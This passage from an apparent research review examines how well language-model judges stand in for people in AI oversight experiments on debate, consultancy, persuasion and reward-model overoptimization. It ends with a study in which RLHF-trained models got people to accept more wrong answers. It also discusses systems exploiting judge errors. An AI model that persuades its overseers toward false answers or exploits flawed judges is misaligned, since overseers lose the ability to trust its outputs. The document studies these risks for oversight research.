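where $s$ is 1 if GPT-5 supported the proposition and −1 if it opposed it, so a positive shift is always towards GPT-5's side.

In 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid, 44 people moved by only 4 points on average. The other 40 moved by 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average over everyone was about 23 points, but a stand-in that moved 23 points every time would behave like neither group. The researchers had set their clustering method to find two groups, so the split doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people, but people did vary in how far they moved.

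#### How the belief network updates

Their simulated target contains the network of related beliefs described earlier, with three or four beliefs attached to each proposition. It keeps a probability for every combination of true and false answers. For each claim in the persuader's message, a language model estimates the claim's relevance $r$ to a belief, the degree $p$ to which it supports the persuader's side, and its use of logic, emotion and authority. Weighting those appeals by what the simulated person responds to gives the claim's force, $\phi$. The calculation is then

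$$f = \frac{\phi\, r}{3}, \qquad u = 2(p - 0.5)$$

$$LR = \begin{cases} 1 + f u & \text{if } u > 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 + f|u|} & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

When the persuader argues for the proposition by defending a belief that supports it, the program multiplies by $LR$ the probability of every combination in which that belief is true, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

When $\phi$, $r$ and $p$ all equal 1, $LR$ is 4/3, and a single claim raises a belief held at 50% to 57%. If someone who holds the belief has a 66% chance of accepting the proposition and someone who doesn't has a 34% chance, the claim raises agreement with the proposition only slightly, from 50% to about 52%.

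The prompted models could move much more abruptly. Moore's team tested them with a naive persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. In one case it moved a model by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments had moved the same model by less than one. On average, the prompted models moved 8 to 10 points more for the naive persuader than for GPT-5, while the network moved 7 points less.

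The network's result follows largely from its design. A bare assertion contains almost no logic, emotion or authority, so its force is close to zero. None of the human groups faced the naive persuader, so the researchers are assuming that people would mostly ignore it. That assumption is reasonable, but the test can't confirm that the network is persuaded as much as a person would be.

The prompted models were also easier to move in one direction than the other. One began at 1% agreement that felons should regain the right to vote and rose to 93% when the persuader argued in favor. When it began at 99% and the persuader argued against, it stayed at 99%. Across matched pairs, the average difference between the two directions was 15 points for a plain prompt, 24 for a prompt that described the network, and 8 for the network itself. In an oversight experiment, such a judge could appear to favor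 the truth only because it is easier to move toward the answer that happens to be true.

#### How the human-likeness score was made

The network scored 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for a model with a plain prompt. GPT-5.4, rather than human raters, gave these scores after reading each conversation and the belief ratings. It was instructed to consider both the target's writing style and whether the changes in belief looked human.

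Style may account for much of the gap. The network's prompt called for short, natural replies and included suggested phrases for conceding or objecting, while the plain prompt only instructed the model to reply as the target participant. A fairer test would give GPT-5.4 only the belief ratings, or use the same language model and style instructions for every target. The size of the human sample is also unclear, because the paper reports 50 conversations of each type but lists only 32 in the human group it drew from.

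Moore and colleagues also compared the simulations with what particular people did, which is better evidence. They gave each simulated target a real person's starting beliefs, reran the conversation, and measured how far the target's final beliefs and changes in related beliefs were from that person's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both prompted models. Using one person to predict another with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151.

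The network therefore leads by about a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale, on a single proposition, and the researchers call the result a pilot. They conclude that prompted models fail to reproduce how human beliefs change, but their evidence comes mainly from GPT-5.4's scores and the artificial tests. This comparison found almost no difference, though it used only beliefs from before and after the conversation and could have missed differences during it.

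#### Setting the speed of belief change

The equations that Cheng and colleagues borrowed from economics let an experimenter choose how fast a stand-in changes its mind. In one of them, the new belief $\mu$ is a weighted average of the Bayesian answer $\nu$ and a reference belief $\nu^*$:

$$\mu = \chi \nu^* + (1-\chi)\nu$$

A juror who starts at 20% and would reach 50% under Bayes' rule stops at 35% if the reference belief is the starting point and $\chi = 0.5$. The experimenter still has to find out which value of $\chi$ best describes people.

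Even without such an equation, the order of the evidence affected the models' verdicts. The researchers presented the evidence from each trial in three portions, starting with either the strongest or the weakest evidence for conviction. Under Bayes' rule, the order shouldn't matter once all the evidence is in. The models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, although their conviction rates fell sharply as weaker evidence followed. Telling them to use Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect.

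People also react to the order of evidence, but the court records can't show whether they do so to the same degree, because a verdict records only the court's decision, not what it believed after each witness. The fitted equations matched more real verdicts than persona prompts did. This supports them as predictions of outcomes but not as descriptions of how beliefs changed, since many different paths of belief lead to the same outcome.

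Training a model to follow an equation leaves a similar gap, because the reward depends on the equation and not on people. The training is also imprecise: Llama-3.1-8B's average error afterward was 17.5 percentage points, about three-quarters of the 23 points by which GPT-5 moved people in the conversations about social media.

The choice of equation matters too. Models trained only on Grether's equation transferred best to Bayes' rule, which closely resembles it, and worst to motivated updating, in which a person balances accuracy against staying close to a preferred belief. A stand-in trained on the wrong account of human belief would probably not correct itself on a judge's task that called for a different one.

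### When the choice of target changes the winner

Which persuader looks best can depend on the target. Moore and colleagues ran the naive persuader and five recent models against each of their simulated targets. The naive persuader came second of six against the plain-prompted model and first against the model whose prompt described the network, but last against the network itself. These rankings conflict, so at least some of them must be wrong for people, but nobody ran the same contest on people, so we can't tell which.

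Another study led by Jared Moore, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), did replace a simulated target with people. In the study, people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, play a persuasion game. The target chooses one of three policy proposals but lacks four of the nine facts about their effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. Revealing two of the missing facts makes the target choose that proposal, but revealing all four makes it choose a different one.

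The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half of the games, and had to ask in the other half. The first target was a bot that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given what it knew. It answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing. People then played the target, first with assigned values and later with their own. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

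| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| People, assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People, assigned values | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| People, own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People, own values | Visible | 54% | 94% |

When the target's knowledge and values were visible, o3 did better than human persuaders with every type of target. When they were hidden, human persuaders did clearly better than o3 with the bot, but not with people. o3 was ahead in both experiments with human targets, but neither lead was statistically significant, so the results don't establish that the ranking reversed.

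The target did make a difference. Human persuaders beat o3 by 23 points when the target was the bot, but o3 beat them by 17 points when the targets were people with assigned values. That is a change of 40 points, with a standard error of about 11 if we ignore that some people played several games. An experimenter who had used only the bot would have concluded that o3 was a poor persuader whenever it couldn't see the target's mind, and would have badly underestimated its effect on people.

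To look for the cause, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a person. With assigned values and hidden information, human persuaders persuaded 34% of people but would have persuaded only 2% of bots. o3 persuaded 51% of people but would also have persuaded only 2% of bots.

Gullibility doesn't explain this, because people always chose at least as well as the bot would have. Their choice was the same as the bot's 61% of the time, different but equally good 20% of the time, and better 19% of the time. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader without ending up worse off. People may also have volunteered information that the bot would not have revealed. o3's messages to the bot included an average of 4.7 questions per game about what it knew or valued. Its messages to people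 included only 0.4, and it still won half of the games with people.

The human results leave out 182 of 413 games with assigned values, and 224 of 422 with people's own values, because the target's first choice didn't fit those values. Removing these games was reasonable for studying persuasion, since someone who has misread the proposals may change their choice for other reasons. But human overseers will sometimes misread the question too. The remaining samples were small, and o3's 94% comes from just 18 games.

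The bot isn't a language model, so the study can't show whether a prompted model would have behaved more like the bot or more like people. But it is evidence against using a strictly rational judge as a cautious approximation of a person, because the bot made o3 look less persuasive than it was. When testing whether an AI system can sway its overseers, underestimating its persuasiveness is more dangerous than overestimating it.

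### Measuring true and false persuasion separately

An experimenter can check a stand-in on the premise of debate directly, using questions with known answers. Each judge first states a probability $p$ that the correct answer is right, then reads an argument for one randomly chosen side and states it again. The average shifts towards the true and the false positions are

$$T = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} \mid \text{argument for the true answer}\,]$$

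$$F = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}} \mid \text{argument for the false answer}\,]$$

The experimenter gives people and the stand-in the same arguments and measures how far true and false arguments move each of them. Reporting only the difference between the two shifts, or only their average, would hide serious mismatches. Suppose true arguments move people by 20 points and false ones by 12. A stand-in with shifts of 10 and 2 has the same eight-point difference, but false arguments barely move it. Another with shifts of 12 and 20 has the same average as people, but false arguments move it more than true ones.

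A judge who already assigns the correct answer a 90% probability can raise that probability by only 10 points but lower it by 90, so a model that can already answer the question correctly will have a small $T$ however good the argument is. The comparison should use people and models with similar starting beliefs, or questions that neither can answer alone. Some judges should read an unrelated text instead of an argument, because being asked twice can change an answer.

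If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 people per side give a margin of error of about 5 points for each average. If several people read each argument, the experimenter can also check, separately for true and false arguments, whether the ones that move people most also move the stand-in most. In a conversation, asking for the probability after every turn shows whether people and the stand-in move at the same point and whether they drift back. A full debate shows only the net effect of both sides, so it's better to measure the two shifts with single arguments first.

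A stand-in whose $F$ is smaller than people's will make dishonest debaters look less dangerous than they are. If its $T$ is smaller, the experiment will understate how much an honest debater can help, and a useful procedure may look like a failure.

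## Experiments that used both human and model judges

Another way to test a stand-in is to run a whole oversight experiment with both human and model judges and see whether the conclusions match. Three studies of debate did this: Khan and colleagues used stories hidden from the judges, Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used statements about little-known technology. Debate made people more accurate in all three, but the results for models varied much more.

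The table shows judges' accuracy before and after each procedure. For the stories, the first figure comes from judges who answered without any help.

| Task and debaters | Judge | Verdicts | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories; GPT-4-Turbo | 21 people | 953 on 47 questions | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| | GPT-4-Turbo | Same 47 questions, answers in both orders | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
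| COVID-19 claims; GPT-4o with reference sources | 68 people, 51 of them for debate | 448 per procedure | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| | GPT-4o with personas | | – | 78.5% afterwards |
| | GPT-4o without a persona | | – | 69.8% afterwards |
| Little-known technology; Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 people | 80 consultancy, 92 debate | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 192 consultancy, 190 debate | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
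| | Claude Sonnet 4 with injected beliefs | 400 consultancy, 396 debate | 51.5% → 48.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

### Stories that neither judge could read

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over no help, both for people and for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of their four model judges. But debate beat consultancy by 10 points with people and by 22 points with the model. Predicting the human results from the model's would have given the right gain over no help but more than twice the actual lead over consultancy.

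The mismatch comes from consultancy, which raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. It also depends on the scale. People made few errors with consultancy, so debate had less room to improve on it. The alternative is to measure the share of errors that debate removes:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{e_{\text{other}} - e_{\text{debate}}}{e_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $e$ is the error rate with debate or with the procedure it is compared to. People were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, so debate removed 45% of their errors. The model was wrong in 46% of consultancies and 24% of debates, so debate removed a similar share of its errors, 48%. But the gains over no help no longer match on this scale, where debate removed 70% of people's errors and 54% of the model's. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

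People and models judged the same 47 questions with debate and consultancy, but people's 60% score without help came from a separate batch of 24. If those 24 questions were five points easier to guess than the other 47, debate's true gain for people was 33 points, not 28. The exact match between people's gain and the model's is therefore partly luck.

Forty-seven questions are also too few to measure the model's accuracy precisely. Each of its percentages has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the 12-point difference between debate's lead over consultancy with the model as judge and its lead with human judges could be due to chance. Debate's lead with the model is itself well established, because debate also beat consultancy with every model judge on a larger set of 400 questions.

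Models may do badly with consultancy because they trust the consultant too readily. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had instead failed to draw the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. Only 14% of their errors came from going along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

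Experimenters would not have learned how well people do with consultancy by testing stronger models. A stronger model judge did much better with debate but hardly any better with consultancy. Anyone who extended this trend to people, the most accurate judges of all, would have expected a consultant to help them little.

### Claims that people already had views on

Rahman and colleagues' main comparison of people with models covers only debate. GPT-4o without a persona almost matched people's accuracy, while GPT-4o with personas was 8.4 points more accurate than people. If each figure comes from 448 independent verdicts, the 8.4-point gap is almost three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance.

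Imitating people therefore made the model a better judge but a worse stand-in, although even without personas its errors matched people's only loosely.

People were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this may be partly because more thoughtful judges were selected for the debates. The debate judges were only 1.8 points more accurate at the start, so they didn't know much more, but they may have made better use of what they read. Model judges aren't selected this way, so the 10-point difference between debate and consultancy isn't quite the right benchmark for them.

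Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5. As with the stories, judges differed more in how they responded to a single adviser than to two opposing ones.

The published results also show that people accepted the consultant's answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 63% when it was wrong. These rates are very close to the 82% and 62% in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Because the two studies were quite different, their similar rates are a useful target for a stand-in to match in consultancy.

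### Did debate help people more than models?

The title of Carro and colleagues' study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describes a difference between people and models. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate changed people's accuracy and, separately, whether it changed each model's. They report no test of whether people's accuracy improved more than a model's.

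Separate significance tests can't make this comparison, because significance depends on the number of verdicts as well as the size of the change. Among the 45 people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose by 24 points, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but the group was too small for this to be significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.163$). GPT-5.2's accuracy rose less than a quarter as much, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but that change was significant ($p = 0.044$).

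#### A direct comparison

The published figures allow a rough direct test. If a share $c$ of judges switches from wrong to right and a share $l$ from right to wrong, accuracy changes by $c - l$, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{c + l - (c-l)^2}{n}}$$

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, which raised accuracy by 16.3 percentage points (standard error 4.9). The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 with injected beliefs fell by 1.5 points (standard error 1.9). The difference is 17.8 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so debate helped people more than it helped Claude.

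Other models' gains were closer to people's. With injected beliefs, GPT-4o gained 7.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9, both statistically significant. People gained 9.2 points more than GPT-4o and 6.5 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but either difference could be due to chance. These calculations treat verdicts as independent, which is only roughly true because the models judged each debate more than once.

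The human gain of 16.3 points also comes from only one of three groups that read a debate and gave a verdict. The other two groups, from separate experiments, gave their verdicts before discussing the debate with others, and gained 11.0 points (127 people) and 3.8 points (105 people). Together, the three groups went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10.2 points with a margin of error of about 5. This is a more reliable estimate of how much debate helped people, and it almost equals Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain.

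In the group that gained 3.8 points, each person later joined a discussion with two model judges, one injected with a true belief and the other with a false one. These models had also judged the debates, and their average accuracy rose from 52.9% to 65.7%, a gain of 12.8 points. The models gained more than the people here, but with so few people this difference could also be due to chance.

The title is therefore too broad. Debate helped people more than it helped Claude Sonnet 4, and the same calculation gives a clear difference for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with injected beliefs, but not for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Debate did harm some of the small open models. Gemma-3-4B, for example, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without injected beliefs.

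The claim that debate helps people but consultancy does not has the same weakness. People were 8.9 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with a margin of error of 15. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is larger, at 18.8 points with a margin of 17, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

#### How much the judge already knew

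Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and without injected beliefs the models already had most of the answers.

The human data can show how much this matters. Across the three groups, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers after a debate and abandoned 16% of their right ones. For a judge who changes answers at these rates and starts with accuracy $a$, accuracy after the debate is

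$$a' = (1 - 0.16)\,a + 0.35\,(1 - a)$$

Such a judge gains from debate when $a$ is below about 69% and loses when $a$ is higher. A judge that started at Claude's 85.3% and responded to debate as people did would fall to about 77%, slightly below the 78.9% that Claude fell to. Claude's decline without injected beliefs is therefore not evidence that it responds to debate worse than people do.

This calculation assumes that well-informed people would abandon right answers as often as the participants did. Many participants were probably guessing, and someone who knows that Concorde flew is harder to persuade otherwise. Well-informed people might therefore lose less accuracy than Claude did. Testing this would require human judges who get about 85% of the questions right before the debate.

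Prior knowledge explains less about the results with injected beliefs, because those judges started at about 50% accuracy. If Claude had corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates as people, it would have reached about 60%, but it stayed at 51%. GPT-4o reached the 61% that those rates predicted for it. It also changed its answers much as people did, correcting 31% of its wrong ones and abandoning 13% of its right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended close to its predicted 60%, but its pattern of changes was less like people's, correcting 23% of its wrong answers and abandoning only 4% of its right ones.

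#### The other explanations

Carro and colleagues' second explanation is a narrow capability gap. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to learn much from it, while the small open models may be too weak to assess its arguments. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap. It also doesn't explain why gains ranged from zero to 10 points among models that all started near 50% with injected beliefs, unless their abilities differed in a way that nobody measured.

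The third explanation is imperfect belief injection. The conflicting instructions may have led some models to defend an assigned belief, and Claude's verdicts fit this explanation. After a debate, Claude's accuracy rose slightly when its injected belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and fell when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%), whereas people with false beliefs became much more accurate.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned a false one, probably because it often deferred to the consultant. People in the study did not show this pattern of keeping an assigned belief in a debate but yielding to a single adviser. In consultancy, their accuracy fell by two or three points whichever belief they started with.

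### Changes to the procedure

Experimenters often use model judges to choose between versions of a procedure before trying the best one on people. This requires the same versions to work best with both kinds of judge, even if the judges differ in accuracy. Khan et al. and Carro et al. tried several changes with both model and human judges, and the results often differed between the two.

In the story experiments, letting the judge comment and ask questions during the debate did not change people's accuracy but lowered the model judge's. The questions in the models' interactive debates came from GPT-4-Turbo rather than a person, so they may have been worse. An experimenter who relied on the model result would have rejected interactive debate, even though it did not lower people's accuracy.

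Combining several verdicts improved accuracy more with human judges than with GPT-4-Turbo. Pooling up to six human verdicts on a question, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and pooling also helped with consultancy. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by four points with debate and lowered it slightly with consultancy. Pooling helped more with people partly because several people are more varied than one model asked several times. The human verdicts may also have covered different debates on the same question, in which case pooling would have evened out differences between debates as well as between judges.

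Groups of people who discussed a debate after reading it were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though they became more confident. Discussion didn't make panels of three or seven copies of Claude more accurate either. But panels of seven that mixed models from several companies, each with a different persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Only the Claude panels happened to match the human result, although the mixed panels might seem a better imitation of a group of people.

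Human and model judges also differ in how reliable their confidence is. Human judges of the story debates were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. Keeping only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. In the experiments on little-known technology, people's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Claude, when given a false belief, was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, because its confidence followed the belief. A rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to a second judge could therefore work with people but fail with a model like this.

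Results from human and model judges partly agreed when the debaters were changed. Khan and colleagues used a tournament with model judges to rate how persuasive each debater was, on the Elo scale used in chess. They then showed people debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60), instead of GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141). People were less accurate with both, as expected from the ratings. But their accuracy was nearly the same for the two weaker debaters, even though the ratings of those two differed by more than twice as much as those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

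For model judges, a gap of 139 points means that the higher-rated debater should win about 69% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-139/400}} \approx 0.69$$

Khan and colleagues conclude that people would rank debaters differently. That is plausible, but people never saw the two weaker debaters argue against each other. One debater can also be more persuasive than another yet produce the same accuracy, if it is better at arguing for both the right and the wrong answer.

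### Whether the information gap explains the pattern

Studies with only one kind of judge suggest that debate is more likely to help when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues, who used only model judges, found that debate beat consultancy across their tasks. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat having the judge answer directly. Without a hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over direct answering, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

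According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate made no difference on code and logic tasks where the debaters had no such advantage.

Khan and colleagues had similar trouble before they settled on stories hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of answering on nine of ten standard tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. Debate didn't help either when GPT-4 argued before a weaker judge, Claude 2. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments.

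Two studies with human judges show that an information gap between debaters and judges makes debate useful only if the debaters can find the decisive evidence and have enough room to present it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested short debates on difficult QuALITY questions, using arguments written by people and judges who did not have full access to the text. Debate didn't improve the judges' accuracy, and a follow-up with two turns didn't either. In the longer debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges did ten points better than with consultancy when people argued, but no better when GPT-4 did.

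More specifically, the studies with both kinds of judge suggest that people and models agree when the information gap is about equally large for both. Neither people nor GPT-4-Turbo could see the hidden story, and both gained 28 points in that experiment. Whether there is a gap depends on what the judge already knows as well as on the experiment's design. The facts about little-known technology were new to many people but probably familiar to the models, so people faced a gap that the models mostly did not, even though the experiment hid no text from anyone.

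Injecting a false belief doesn't create the same gap, because a model told that supersonic airliners never existed may still know about Concorde.

The COVID-19 study falls between the other two. The debaters had reference sources that the judges lacked, but GPT-4o may have memorized some of the published claims. Memorization could help explain why the judge with personas did better than the human judges, but not why the same model did worse without a persona.

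Human judges and GPT-4-Turbo knew equally little about the stories, but the humans gained three times as much from a consultant. This information gap determines how much a judge needs the debaters, but not how well the judge questions an adviser or notices missing evidence.

Debate's lead over consultancy has been surprisingly stable with human judges. It was 10 points with human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues, 10 with the hidden stories, 10 with the COVID-19 claims and 9 with little-known technology. With model judges, it ranged from 22 points for GPT-4-Turbo on the stories to between 2 and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Among human judges, though, debate removed 45% of consultancy errors on the stories but only 17% on technology. The lead also depends on the debaters, so experimenters cannot rely on it being ten points.

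The evidence for the information-gap explanation is thin. Only the experiment with hidden stories gave people and models a gap of nearly equal size, and it also differed from the others in its debaters, questions and judges. A better test would use texts written after the models' training ended and keep the debaters and questions the same. Half of the human judges and half of the model judges would read the text before the debate. If the explanation is right, debate should help both the people and the models who haven't read the text, and help those who have only a little.

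## Training a system against a model judge

In the comparisons so far, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. When developers train a system on a judge's verdicts, the system shifts towards whatever the judge approves, including answers approved by mistake. Training against a model judge that closely matches people on ordinary answers can therefore lead a system to produce answers on which the judge and people disagree.

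### How a small disagreement grows

Suppose a model judge and a person agree on 95% of a system's answers, approving 60% of these and rejecting the rest. The other 5% are of a type that the model always approves and the person always rejects. If training raises the share of this type to $y$, the model approves $0.6 + 0.4y$ of all answers and the person approves $0.6(1-y)$.

| Share of the special type | Model approves | Person approves | They agree |
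|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (before training) | 62% | 57% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model judge approves ordinary answers 60% of the time and special answers every time, so training makes special answers more common. A developer who sees only the judge's verdicts will think the system is getting better.

The same thing can happen without any training if the developer uses best-of-$n$ sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. With 64 answers, the chance that at least one is of the special type is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%. If the judge scores that type highest, the developer will nearly always pick an answer the person would reject.

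The effect of training also depends on the direction of the disagreement. If the person approved the special 5% of answers and the model rejected them, agreement would still be 95%, but the system would learn to give fewer of these good answers without learning to produce bad ones. Before training, an experimenter should therefore measure how often the judge approves answers that people reject.

Even the agreement rate may be too high if the experimenter adjusted the judge's prompt to match a few human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 cases reached 80% exact agreement with human labels on those cases, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 15 were among the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

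### Overoptimization with simulated labelers

Overoptimization means training so hard against an imperfect judge that the judge's scores keep rising while real quality falls. AlpacaFarm provides the clearest comparison of human and simulated labels on this point. Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on the labelers' choices, then optimized instruction-following models against it in several ways, including best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

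They did this with labels from people, from the pool of thirteen simulated labelers with a quarter of the choices reversed, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. They measured quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. People evaluated the models trained on human labels, and simulated judges evaluated the others.

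With labels from humans or from the noisy pool, the win rate rose as the reward increased, then fell. With plain GPT-4 labels, it kept rising as far as the experiment went. Dubois and colleagues point out that anyone relying on GPT-4 would wrongly conclude that training could continue for much longer than it can. GPT-4's labels also made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO's answers (a win rate of 55%, against 51%).

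The single prompt's consistent preferences probably hid the overoptimization, because a reward model could learn them well, which left few mistakes to exploit. To find out which part of the pool's design mattered, the researchers used best-of-$n$ sampling to test GPT-4 and the pool, each with and without random reversals. Neither showed overoptimization without reversals. With reversals, the effect was strongest for the pool, but GPT-4 seemed to show it too.

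However, the noisy pool did not predict the human result independently. Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the choices, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. That rate also made the pool more variable than people. A rough calculation, which treats all pairs of answers as equally hard, suggests that reversing about 12% would have matched human variability. The same calculation reproduces the variability the researchers measured at 25%. Since even 17.5% did not make the win rate fall, a pool as variable as people would probably not have shown overoptimization.

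Random variation is therefore unlikely to fully explain why overoptimization occurred with human labels. People's choices may also depend on qualities that a reward model cannot learn from 10,000 comparisons. An experimenter who adds noise until a known human result appears has little reason to trust the same noise level on a new question.

AlpacaFarm also shows that which model judge is better depends on its purpose. The noisy pool was a better stand-in for people than GPT-4 because training against it revealed overoptimization, but GPT-4's labels trained a better model. Before PPO, people preferred the starting model's answers to Davinci003's 44% of the time. PPO raised this to 55% with human labels and 50% with GPT-4's labels, but left it at 43% with the noisy pool's.

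The simulation was still a good guide to which method to use with people. The six methods that the researchers trained with both simulated and human labels ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). But the simulation was a poor guide to how strongly to optimize, because the best settings differed. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the researchers set it ten times higher with human labels than with simulated ones.

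### A reward model in the human role

Overoptimization can also occur when the labels contain no random errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized against those models, and tracked the gold score.

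The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of $d$, the distance that the system had moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

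Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they disappear. With best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it still held up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the loss of quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

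Gao and colleagues also explain why random error in the scores alone would not produce this curve. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score} = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, the real gain is only half the apparent gain, but a higher score still means better quality on average. Quality falls only if the errors depend on the answer. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Such errors may also explain how random reversals did harm in AlpacaFarm, since a reward model that learns from mislabeled pairs can pick up false patterns, which become stable errors that a system can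 exploit.

These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the model that labeled its training data. The labeler also differs from people, which is a further source of overoptimization and, according to Gao and colleagues, the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their reward models may make similar errors, so the simulated setting may not match the real one. According to their formula, updating the reward model with fresh labels during training should delay the fall. But fresh labels from the same stand-in can't correct mistakes that it makes and people don't.

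The same caution applies when a model measures the final quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well. Its peak shows where they stopped rising, but win rates judged by people could peak earlier or later.

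### What people accepted after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write programs. They had people judge the models' output from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes per program, which they could run and test.

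No human judged the system's answers during training. For the stories, the reward came from a model trained either on the human judgments collected by Khan and colleagues or on general preferences between chatbot answers. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers people accepted |
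|---|---|---|---|
| Stories; judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories; general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

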